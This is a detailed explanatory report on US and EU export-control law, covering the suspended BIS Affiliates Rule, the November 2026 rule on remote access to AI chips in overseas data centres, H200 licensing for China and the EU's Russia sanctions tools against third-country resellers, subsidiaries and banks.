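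A company can also make itself hard to recognise. Swiftdata, Megaspeed's parent, moved its registered office in April 2026 to an address where The Straits Times later found an interior design firm. Swiftdata has since moved again. BIS sometimes lists an address when many suspicious companies share it, but this doesn't help identify companies that have moved away.

BIS acknowledged that it had spent much of its time listing affiliates one by one, and that their owners could always create more. Each listing requires research, a committee vote and a published rule, and this process takes far longer than registering another company.

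### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS replaced the old standard with the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties combined. It also covers affiliates of companies on a separate list of military end users and affiliates of some parties under Treasury sanctions. BIS took the 50% threshold from OFAC's rule for blocked parties.

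The table gives examples of the arithmetic.

| Ownership | Does the rule cover the company? |
|---|---|
| Two listed companies own 30% and 20% of firm B | Yes, because 30% + 20% = 50% |
| A listed company owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C | Yes, both B and C |
| A listed company owns 25% of C directly and 50% of B, which owns another 25% of C | Yes, both B and C, because B's whole stake counts and 25% + 25% = 50% |
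| A listed company owns 49% of B and chooses most of its directors | No |
| A listed company owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C | No, neither B nor C |
| A listed company owns all of an American company | No, because the rule covers only foreign companies |

If a listed company owns half of B, B owns half of C and C owns half of D, the rule covers D because each company in the chain owns half of the next. The seller does not multiply the percentages, which would give the listed company's economic interest in D as only 12.5% (50% × 50% × 50%). The rule does not cover a firm that a listed company runs through a 49% stake and a majority on the board. The National Law Review describes this as a test of ownership, not control.

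When an affiliate's owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the affiliate. In BIS's example, Company A owns 35% of Company C, and Company B owns 15%. Suppliers need a licence to send anything to A, with a presumption of denial. For B, they need a licence only for controlled goods, and applications are reviewed case by case. A's restrictions apply to C, and would still apply if A owned 15% and B owned 35%.

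Footnotes also apply to affiliates. Suppose a Huawei company with footnote 1 owns 15% of a joint venture in Vietnam, and another listed company with no footnote owns 35%. A Taiwanese factory that used American machines to make a simple appliance controller would need a US licence to sell it to the venture, just as if it were selling to Huawei.

A seller can violate the rule without knowing who owns its customer, because liability is strict. If it knows that a listed company has a stake in the customer but not how large the stake is, it must determine the size, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. A significant minority stake or a shared director is only a warning sign that calls for more investigation.

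An affiliate that thinks the rule treats it unfairly can ask the committee to exclude it. But an exclusion modifies the owner's entry, so it needs the same unanimous vote as a removal.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) provided for the rule to return automatically a year later. Just before that date, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the suspension is not a repeal. The law firm also thinks sellers must still resolve unclear ownership during the suspension, which seems to conflict with BIS's statement that it had suspended every change the rule made. Older warning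 signs about ties to listed companies, however, still apply.

### Name lists or ownership rules

The committee has at least looked at evidence about each company it names on the Entity List, and a small reseller can check a customer's name in seconds on the US government's free search page. Under the Affiliates Rule, that search would no longer be enough, because the page does not show unlisted affiliates. The reseller would also have to trace the customer's owners, and their owners in turn, in countries where company records may be incomplete or closed.

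Most of this cost would fall on sellers whose customers turn out to have no listed owner. When BIS suspended the rule, it estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by only 245 over the year. Sellers would have to check the ownership of far more foreign customers than that. BIS argues that companies should already be doing this work for OFAC's 50% rule. That is a fair expectation of large exporters, but less fair for a Malaysian reseller that trades in ringgit and has never had to deal with OFAC.

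The rule can also be both too broad and too narrow. It would cover a company in which several listed firms are passive investors, even if none of them could obtain its chips. A listed owner that controls a half-owned subsidiary could avoid the rule by selling 1% of it to a friend. BIS asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would catch more such evasion but also more harmless investments. A test based on control would match the risk more closely, but sellers can check who owns a company more easily than who controls it.

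For large corporate groups, the ownership rule is clearly better. If it had been in force in 2023, the listing of Inspur Group would have covered its majority-owned subsidiaries abroad from the first day, but not its American ones. The Reuters documents connect some of Megaspeed's deals with Aivres, an American server company linked to Inspur. The rule would not cover Aivres, however much of it Inspur owned.

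The ownership rule would have done much less about Megaspeed before the listing, because it has no effect until BIS names an owner, and neither Swiftdata nor Alibaba was on the Entity List. With the rule in force, BIS could have named Swiftdata and automatically covered the companies below it. Apex would still have needed its own entry, as would MSFusion if its denial is true. While the rule is suspended, Swiftdata can register another subsidiary that is not on any list.

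For the fastest chips, the licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries already covers part of the gap. It applies without a committee vote, even to companies that BIS has never heard of. BIS restated the requirement in May 2026 after reports that Chinese AI companies might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). But the requirement would not catch a front company whose registered owner is Singaporean, and it does not apply to the ordinary parts and slower chips that the Entity List can cover.

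Even a correct and current entry works only if sellers and resellers obey it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* cites a November 2026 Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought Nvidia's H200 chips the month before, although the university was already on a US export blacklist.

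## Licensing by destination and by remote use: chips in overseas data centres

A Chinese company can train an AI model by renting chips in a data centre abroad, uploading its data and downloading the finished model. Until November 2026 the United States generally did not restrict such rentals, even when it barred the same company from buying the chips.

The gap arose because BIS did not treat selling computing power as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that such sales were outside the EAR because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. In October 2023 BIS restricted the supply of advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not expressly say whether a Malaysian data centre's chips were "for" the Chinese companies that rented them.

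Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Their imports are only a rough guide to how much computing power Chinese companies rented there, since the data centres also had other customers and some of the chips probably went on to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to avoid the limits on physical exports.

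For the United States, renting out chips remotely is less risky than selling them to China in one respect, because the data centre can cut the customer off later. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control where computing power accumulated by requiring export licences for chips almost everywhere. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had almost free access to chips, and countries under a US arms embargo almost none. Most others, including Malaysia, would have faced limits on quantity. A customer could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, equivalent to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of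 26.9 million. The rule would also have limited what Chinese companies could train abroad by controlling model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule misguided. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, citing the burden on industry and diplomatic tension with "second-tier" countries, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports. The rule was formally rescinded in November 2026.

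### H200 chips for China, but not for Chinese companies abroad

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on direct sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from the United States to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The limit for this treatment is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. AMD's MI325X is just below it at 20,919, and Nvidia's newer B200 is far above it at about 36,000.

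The exporter has to show that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any American order
- production for China will not take foundry capacity away from American customers
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of those to customers in the United States
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips in the United States, though it may test a sample
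- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

If Nvidia has shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it can ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The application must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China from a third country, and for chips that a Chinese company wants to install outside China. If a Chinese company wanted 800 H200s, BIS might let Nvidia ship them from California to the company's data centre in Shanghai, but it would normally refuse to let the company install them in its own data centre in Tokyo. The difference is hard to justify on security grounds, because the United States could more easily inspect the chips in Tokyo or have them cut off. Requiring chips to pass through the United States does make the laboratory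 tests possible, and it lets the government collect a 25% import duty that President Trump imposed on such chips the same month.

BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the change gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, under conditions that are hard to enforce.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

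The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The Treasury and Commerce had argued publicly over Megaspeed days before the release.

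The main provision is Section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. A company counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places. Country Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon.

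The control applies everywhere outside the United States, even in allied countries and in data centres that American companies run. Suppliers cannot use any of the usual licence exceptions, but BIS reviews applications case by case.

To find the aggregate TPP, a supplier adds up the TPP of all the chips to which the customers have access. For H100s, the threshold works out as:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96**

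A data centre can therefore provide 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold, but not 758. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
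| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s are a small part of a modern data centre. They draw about 1 megawatt, whereas BIS, in guidance from May 2025, told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

A cluster of 757 H100s is still enough to train a capable model slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has about the same TPP as the H100, so 757 H100s would need roughly five months for the same work. Training the leading models of 2026 takes far more computing power.

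Law firms describe the threshold slightly differently. Most refer to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that two Chinese customers renting 400 H100s each would together put a data centre over it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company. A cautious operator would add all such customers together.

### Computing power "for" a Chinese company

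The threshold also counts computing power that reaches a Chinese company indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble to the rule extends the control to a customer from elsewhere that trains advanced models for a company in the D:5 group, takes part in such training or provides such a company with advanced models. For example, a chip supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know that a Singaporean start-up is renting 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a client in Beijing. The word "providing" could also cover much more ordinary business, such as a British AI company that rents chips in Norway and sells a Chinese hospital access to its model.

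BIS also reinterpreted its October 2023 control on chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says the control has always applied if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. This test has no minimum size. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

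This reading has angered lawyers more than the new threshold has, because many data centres had relied on the narrower one. National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "significant but contestable". The words "for an entity" can support BIS's reading, since a server that a Chinese company uses full-time is in an obvious sense there for that company. But BIS had told cloud providers that their service was not an export, and it waited three years to explain that the hardware behind the service might need a licence. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) identifies a particular risk for bare-metal rentals, in which one customer has sole use of a physical server.

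### One customer at two sites

BIS added up the computing power at "linked data centres" to stop operators from staying below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing power between two buildings. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. The connection can be digital, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable between them.

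Suppose a Chinese company rents 800 H100s from a Japanese operator, 400 in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka. Each site provides 400 × 15,832, or about 6.3 million TPP, and the two together provide about 12.7 million. The result depends on how the operator connects the sites and how many other chips it has there.

| Arrangement | More than 12 million TPP? | More than 50% of the site? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
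| 800 chips at one site that has 4,000 | Yes | No, 20% | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites that have 2,000 each | Yes | No, 20% | Yes |
| 400 at each of two separate sites that have 2,000 each | No | No, 20% | No |
| 400 at each of two separate sites that have 600 each | No | Yes, 67% | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 control |

Separating the sites therefore works only if the operator has plenty of other customers and actually runs the sites independently. Separation makes the chips less useful for training one large model, which requires them to exchange results constantly. It matters much less for running a finished model, since each site can answer different users.

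A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated companies and use its own software to train one model across all of them. The sites might then count as linked, but a chip seller or an operator would have trouble finding out. BIS would probably have to learn of the arrangement from the customer's records or from several operators.

### When a data centre will not answer

A seller needs a licence under the new control only if it has knowledge of the restricted use, so it might prefer not to ask. BIS therefore expects the seller to obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone from China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. So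 a Norwegian operator that keeps its customer list secret can lose its supply of chips even if it has no Chinese customers.

The control still applies after delivery. Suppose the operator buys 2,000 H100s in December 2026 for European customers and rents 1,000 of them to a Beijing company a year later. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator itself needs a licence. National Law Review notes that sellers who ship without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement.

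### Existing rentals and recommendation systems

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to companies from the D:5 group or Macau have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline is not enough. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open what happens to an operator whose application is still pending. The rule also gives little idea of what BIS will consider in a case-by-case review.

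A more basic problem, according to WilmerHale, is that the rule does not identify which prohibition applies to an operator that only keeps using chips it already has. The rule also does not define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. The operator still has a strong reason to apply, because it will want more chips.

The new control exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than those used to train advanced models. The supplier must file a report to use the exemption. A Chinese shopping site could rent 2,000 H100s in Germany to choose which shoes each visitor sees, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to write product descriptions, because an exempt system must not generate new content. This is difficult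 to check from outside because the same chips can do both jobs.

### Malaysia, its neighbours, Brazil and the UAE

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them or why. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Exports to about 45 countries now require such a licence, according to Legal 500.

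In the five countries, recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the destination-based licence requirement, provided that the supplier reports monthly on the parties, the chips and their destination. This gives an American cloud company in Johor an advantage over a nearby Malaysian competitor, but both need a licence if they are going to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese customer. The exemption for recommender systems does not lift the destination-based requirement for the Malaysian company.

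The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gets much better terms. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it into a group of favoured countries, citing its military partnership with the United States, and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. According to BIS, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American infrastructure. Other recipients in the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes it will grant one. Holland & Knight lists this licence requirement as new, whereas Legal 500 says the November rule preserved the July arrangement.

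| Shipment of H200 servers | Licence because of destination? | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| To a Japanese company in Japan | No | No review |
| To a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| To an American company in Malaysia | No, if the supplier files monthly reports | No review |
| To an approved company in the UAE, with only approved users | No | No review |
| To another company in the UAE | Yes | Presumption of approval |
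| From the United States to China | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| From Malaysia to China | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The remote-access control still applies to every recipient in the table outside China. Even with the UAE's special status, an approved company needs permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

### What the host governments require

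Since July 2025, anyone who exports, transships or moves high-performance American AI chips through Malaysia has needed a Malaysian permit and has had to notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The permit helps the authorities track chips that leave the country, but a data centre in Johor does not need one to rent out chips that stay there. Singapore relies on customs declarations, and its investigation of Megaspeed concerned servers that exporters had declared as bound for Malaysia but that may have gone elsewhere.

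On 13 November, three days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the ministry was also investigating whether companies had re-exported chips. These statements were about Megaspeed and physical diversion, and they do not commit Malaysia to stopping lawful rentals, which bring it investment.

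Washington has given host governments reasons to go further. When BIS reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Commerce also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. It may restrict imports from them, tighten their access to chips or put companies there on the Entity List. Import restrictions would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with chips, much as a secondary sanction on a bank can hurt its other customers.

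### Too weak or too broad

The largest gap is in the United States. National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Tokyo without a licence may therefore be able to rent them in Texas. American authorities can monitor such a rental more easily and demand records from the operator, but this does not stop the customer from transferring its trained model to China.

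The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate access through the cloud directly. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate has not passed it, although Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Senate sponsors from both parties. Representative Michael Lawler, who supports the bill, argued that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access.

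That argument is awkward for BIS because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently thinking it needed the extra power, and then issued the rule without it. But an agency can sensibly ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, and BIS formally regulates the chips rather than the rental service. Its case is strongest when a seller ships new chips to a data centre knowing that the centre will serve Chinese customers, since the EAR have long restricted goods according to their use. The case is weaker for chips that an operator installed lawfully years ago. A company would find either part of the rule hard to challenge, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual law on judicial review of agency decisions.

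Foreign operators will probably complain most about cost. A Norwegian data centre may have to trace the owners of hundreds of customers, and ask what some of them do for their own clients, to show that Chinese companies use fewer than 758 of its H100s. WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy in a year without a licence. Nvidia has long argued that restricting its sales pushes buyers towards Huawei. There is a real risk that Chinese customers who lose their rentals will switch, but the Norwegian operator is less likely to, because it would risk violating the EAR if it bought Huawei's Ascend chips.

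Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be important subjects in the public comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, which leaves it 29 days to make any changes before existing operators need licences.

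## How the European Union reaches companies outside its territory

The European Union's Russia sanctions apply to people and companies with a connection to the EU. The main law, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), covers anyone on EU territory, EU citizens wherever they live, and companies formed under a member state's law, including their foreign branches. It also covers anyone else for business done at least partly in the EU. The EU does not claim control over a chip merely because a European company designed it or a European machine made it.

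A Malaysian company that sells its own stock to Moscow breaks no EU law if no EU citizen or European business is involved. The EU criticises American sanctions that go further, and has a blocking statute against some of them. It restated its own position in July 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), part of the 21st package of Russia sanctions. The regulation states that new rules on the sale of gas tankers "do not have extraterritorial application on non-Union persons and entities".

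The EU puts pressure on foreign companies by restricting the Europeans who deal with them. It requires these Europeans to include certain terms in their contracts and to avoid the foreign suppliers and banks it names.

### The common high-priority list

Several of these rules depend on a list of goods that the EU agreed with the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The four governments chose goods that Russia needs for its weapons, many of which investigators had found in missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine. EU Reporter's *EU adopts 15th sanctions package against Russia* (2024) explains that businesses should take particular care with these goods and that third countries must not re-export them to Russia. The list has 50 customs codes, including these:

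| Customs code | Goods | Example from a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 8542 31 | Processors and controllers | An AI accelerator sold as a chip |
| 8542 32 | Memory chips | High-bandwidth memory, ordinary DRAM |
| 8471 50 | Processing units for computers | Many servers |
| 8517 62 | Equipment that sends, receives or routes data | A network switch |

The list has no performance threshold, so an H100 has the same code as a 50-cent washing-machine controller. This makes sense for controls aimed at Russia, whose drones and missiles mostly use ordinary commercial chips. A seller still has to check the code, because a processor mounted on a card can have a different code from the same processor sold on its own.

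### A Dutch distributor and a Turkish reseller

If a distributor in Eindhoven sells processors to a reseller in Istanbul, Article 12g of the regulation requires the contract to forbid re-export to Russia or for use there. The contract must also include adequate remedies in case the customer breaches this ban, according to the text of the article reproduced by the information service Better Regulation. The duty began on 20 March 2024 and also covers aviation goods, jet fuel and firearms, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *No re-export to Russia clause*. It applies to sales to Turkey, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, but not to partner countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea.

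The European Commission (2024) advises that the clause must be in the contract by the time of export and that exporters should be able to prove this to their national authority. Its model clause includes a financial penalty but leaves the percentage blank.

The distributor must also check the risk of diversion. Since December 2024, EU companies that sell high-priority goods outside the EU and its partner countries have had to assess in writing the risk that the goods will reach Russia and adopt procedures to reduce it. If the Istanbul reseller opened in 2023 and will not name its customers, the distributor should investigate further or refuse the order.

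The Dutch government can also intervene before the sale. In July 2025 the EU created what VATupdate calls a catch-all mechanism for sensitive goods going to third countries, which lets a national authority require a licence if it suspects that a shipment will continue to Russia. The mechanism is much like the "is informed" letters that BIS sends to American suppliers.

Suppose the reseller sells all the processors to a Moscow company for €600,000. Once the distributor finds out, it must inform the Dutch authorities. It can cancel future deliveries and claim the contractual penalty. But if the penalty is 50% of the price the reseller paid, the reseller owes €150,000 and has made a profit of €300,000. The distributor may also have to sue in Turkey, where a small reseller can close before a judge hears the case.

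The reseller has broken its contract, but it has broken EU law only if it did part of the business in the EU. It may well have broken American law, because the US rule for Russia covers many foreign-made processors. BIS could then fine the reseller for the sale even if the Dutch authorities could not.

The distributor is reasonably safe if it included the clause, did the check and had no reason to suspect the sale. It risks prosecution if it left out the clause or ignored obvious warning signs.

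Article 12g requires a promise only from the distributor's direct customer. If the Istanbul company had sold the processors to a trader in Armenia who then sent them to Moscow, the trader might have promised nothing. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506*, part of the 20th sanctions package in April 2026, is stricter about oil tankers. A foreign buyer must promise to impose the ban on the next buyer, who must do the same.

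The April regulation also helps distributors that cut off a suspicious customer. If the Istanbul reseller sells banned goods to Russia and then sues over cancelled deliveries, courts in the EU must reject its claim. Since July, the distributor can try to recover its losses in an EU court if the reseller sues in another country and the distributor has no effective remedy there.

### Subsidiaries outside the EU

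If the Dutch distributor opens a branch in Dubai, the branch must follow EU sanctions, but the regulation does not directly bind a subsidiary formed under UAE law.

The EU dealt with this gap in its 14th sanctions package in June 2024. Finansavisen's *EU strammer inn mot Russlands gasseksport* (2024) reported that EU companies would have to keep their subsidiaries from being used to get around sanctions. Under Article 8a, the parent must use its "best efforts" to ensure that foreign companies it owns or controls do not undermine the sanctions. For high-priority goods, it must also ensure that those companies assess the risk of diversion.

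The best efforts required of a parent company depend on what it can do. A Dutch company that owns all of a Dubai reseller can set its sales policy and dismiss its managers. One that owns half of a joint venture in China may have much less influence, and Chinese law may forbid the venture from complying. An EU citizen who runs the reseller or the venture is personally bound by EU law and could break it by approving a sale to Moscow.

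The duty over subsidiaries is weaker than some governments wanted. Finansavisen named Hungary and Germany as the most difficult negotiators, and according to press reports at the time, Germany had opposed requiring foreign subsidiaries to use the re-export clause themselves.

### Foreign suppliers on EU lists

Annex IV of the regulation lists companies that support Russia's military industry. EU sellers may not supply them with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, or with other sensitive technology, except in a few narrow cases. The Council can add a foreign reseller to the list without showing that the reseller broke EU law.

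The table shows the additions in the four most recent large packages. The figures come from European Outdoor Group's *EU adopts 18th sanctions package against Russia*, Euro2day's *Νέο πακέτο ευρω-κυρώσεων κατά της Μόσχας, χτυπά στην ενέργεια*, the April regulation, and 1848's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*.

| Package | Companies added | Companies outside Russia |
|---|---|---|
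| 18th, July 2025 | 26 | 11, in China, Hong Kong and Turkey |
| 19th, October 2025 | 45 | At least 12, in China and Hong Kong |
| 20th, April 2026 | 60 | At least 17, mostly in China and Hong Kong |
| 21st, July 2026 | 51 | 27, of which 14 in China and Hong Kong |

The EU listed at least 67 third-country companies in just over a year. The July additions included four companies in Turkey, three in Kyrgyzstan and two each in India, Kazakhstan and the UAE. Many of the listed companies are electronics traders or freight forwarders. China retaliated for the July listings with export controls on 14 European organisations, according to the Associated Press's *China slaps export controls on 14 EU entities in retaliation* (2026). The latest additions, on 25 November, were 15 Russian companies, which the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) described as supporting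 the military industry.

The EU can also impose a harsher penalty, an asset freeze, under a separate regulation. This freezes a company's property in the EU and forbids Europeans to provide it with money or goods of any kind. In April the EU sanctioned 16 suppliers in China, the UAE, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Steptoe's *EU Council adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* reports 216 new asset freezes in July, including on three companies in the UAE and one each in Singapore and China. In October the EU added almost 1,600 people and organisations to its sanctions list at once. The EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* describes this as an effort to go deeper into Russia's military supply chains.

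One of the companies the EU listed in April was Yangzhou Yangjie Electronic Technology, a Chinese chip company whose products had turned up in Russian drones and glide bombs. The listing quickly caused trouble for European carmakers. They had come to rely more on Yangjie after earlier EU packages hit some of its Chinese competitors, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν προτείνει 9μηνη άρση κυρώσεων για κινέζικη εταιρεία microchip* (2026). In May the Commission proposed suspending the sanctions for nine months so that carmakers could find other suppliers. The Council then allowed EU companies to wind down their dealings with Yangjie, according to Mayer Brown's *EU Adopts “Mini” Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026).

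The EU had to make this concession for much the same reason the United States backed down over the aluminium producer Rusal. Yangjie makes far simpler chips than TSMC.

### Kyrgyzstan and the ban on sales to a whole country

Naming resellers works poorly if new ones keep appearing in the same country. Article 12f therefore lets the Council ban EU sales of a particular product to an entire country. The ban requires a "continuing and particularly high risk" that the country will be used for circumvention, according to the legal test quoted by the human rights group Freedom for Eurasia.

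The EU created this power in its 11th sanctions package in June 2023 but did not use it for almost three years, according to Defence24's *EU’s 20th sanctions round targets crypto, shadow fleet and third-country loopholes*. The April 2026 package applied it to Kyrgyzstan for two products: metalworking machining centres and equipment that transmits or routes data.

The Council based the decision on trade figures for the first ten months of 2025. Kyrgyz imports of high-priority goods from the EU were almost 800% higher than before the invasion, and Kyrgyz exports of such goods to Russia were 1,200% higher. The regulation gives no amounts, so we can't tell from these percentages how much equipment reached Russia. The Council also noted that the EU's sanctions envoy had repeatedly asked Kyrgyzstan to stop the re-exports, with too little effect.

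A distributor in Eindhoven can no longer sell a network switch to a company in Bishkek, even if that company has never traded with Russia. It can still sell processors there if the contract forbids re-export to Russia and the distributor does a risk assessment, because the EU's ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan covers only two of the 50 high-priority product codes. A Chinese company can sell Chinese-made switches to Kyrgyzstan without breaking EU law.

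Kyrgyzstan was also a relatively easy choice. The EU's listings suggest that many of Russia's suppliers operate from China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE, but banning sales there would cost European exporters much more and could bring stronger retaliation.

The July package created a similar power for crypto services. The Council can now ban Europeans from dealing with any crypto provider in a country that has "systematically and persistently" failed to prevent evasion.

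### Foreign banks

The EU can also bar its own banks and companies from doing business with a named foreign bank. It can name a bank that helps Russia evade sanctions or that connects to SPFS, the Russian central bank's alternative to the SWIFT payment messaging system.

In August 2025 the ban took effect for two small Chinese banks, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank, both near the Russian border. Three banks in Tajikistan followed in November. The Council removed all five in April 2026, after concluding they had closed loopholes and ended the activities it objected to. The removals are some of the better evidence that an EU listing can change a foreign company's behaviour, although the Council was judging its own policy.

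The April package also listed two new banks in Kyrgyzstan, one in Laos and one in Azerbaijan. In July the EU removed the Azerbaijani bank and added another Kyrgyz bank, the Mongolian bank Chinggis Khaan, and the Indian subsidiaries of Russia's Sberbank and VTB. Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/1848* (2026) also counts 14 new crypto providers.

These bans come close to secondary sanctions. The EU cuts off a bank in Laos from European banks for business with Russia that took place outside EU jurisdiction. The EU's order binds only Europeans, but OFAC also acts through orders to American banks when it closes a foreign bank's correspondent account.

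The threat of US sanctions extends further than the threat of EU sanctions. A general warning from OFAC can make foreign banks drop customers before OFAC names anyone, whereas an EU ban generally takes effect only once the Council has named the bank. A bank in Dubai can keep dealing with a bank on the EU list without automatically facing the same ban, although the Council could list it later. The euro is also less important than the dollar in international payments.

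The European Commission announced a 22nd package of sanctions against Russia on 23 November 2026, but the Council still had to approve it (The Korea Times, *EU unveils 22nd Russia sanctions package as war nears sixth year*, 2026). The package would target more crypto and payment networks, including in third countries accused of helping Russia (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*).

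### National penalties

Because each of the 27 member states enforces EU sanctions itself, penalties used to vary widely, and in some countries a breach was only an administrative offence. A 2024 EU directive requires the member states bound by it to treat serious breaches as crimes. For the most serious offences by companies, the maximum fine must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million.

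In 2023 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian-born businessman to 18 months in prison for exporting computer chips and other electronics to Russia after the invasion, and fined his company €200,000. The court could punish both because they operated in the Netherlands. The re-export clause and the duty over subsidiaries came later, and neither appears to have led to a well-known penalty so far.

### What the EU cannot do

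The table compares what American and European authorities can do in some of the situations above.

| Situation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A Turkish reseller sends processors to Moscow | Can fine the reseller if the processors are subject to the EAR | Can list the reseller, and enforce the rules on its EU supplier |
| A European company's Dubai subsidiary sells to Russia | Can penalise the subsidiary if the goods are subject to the EAR | Can penalise the parent if it did not make its best efforts |
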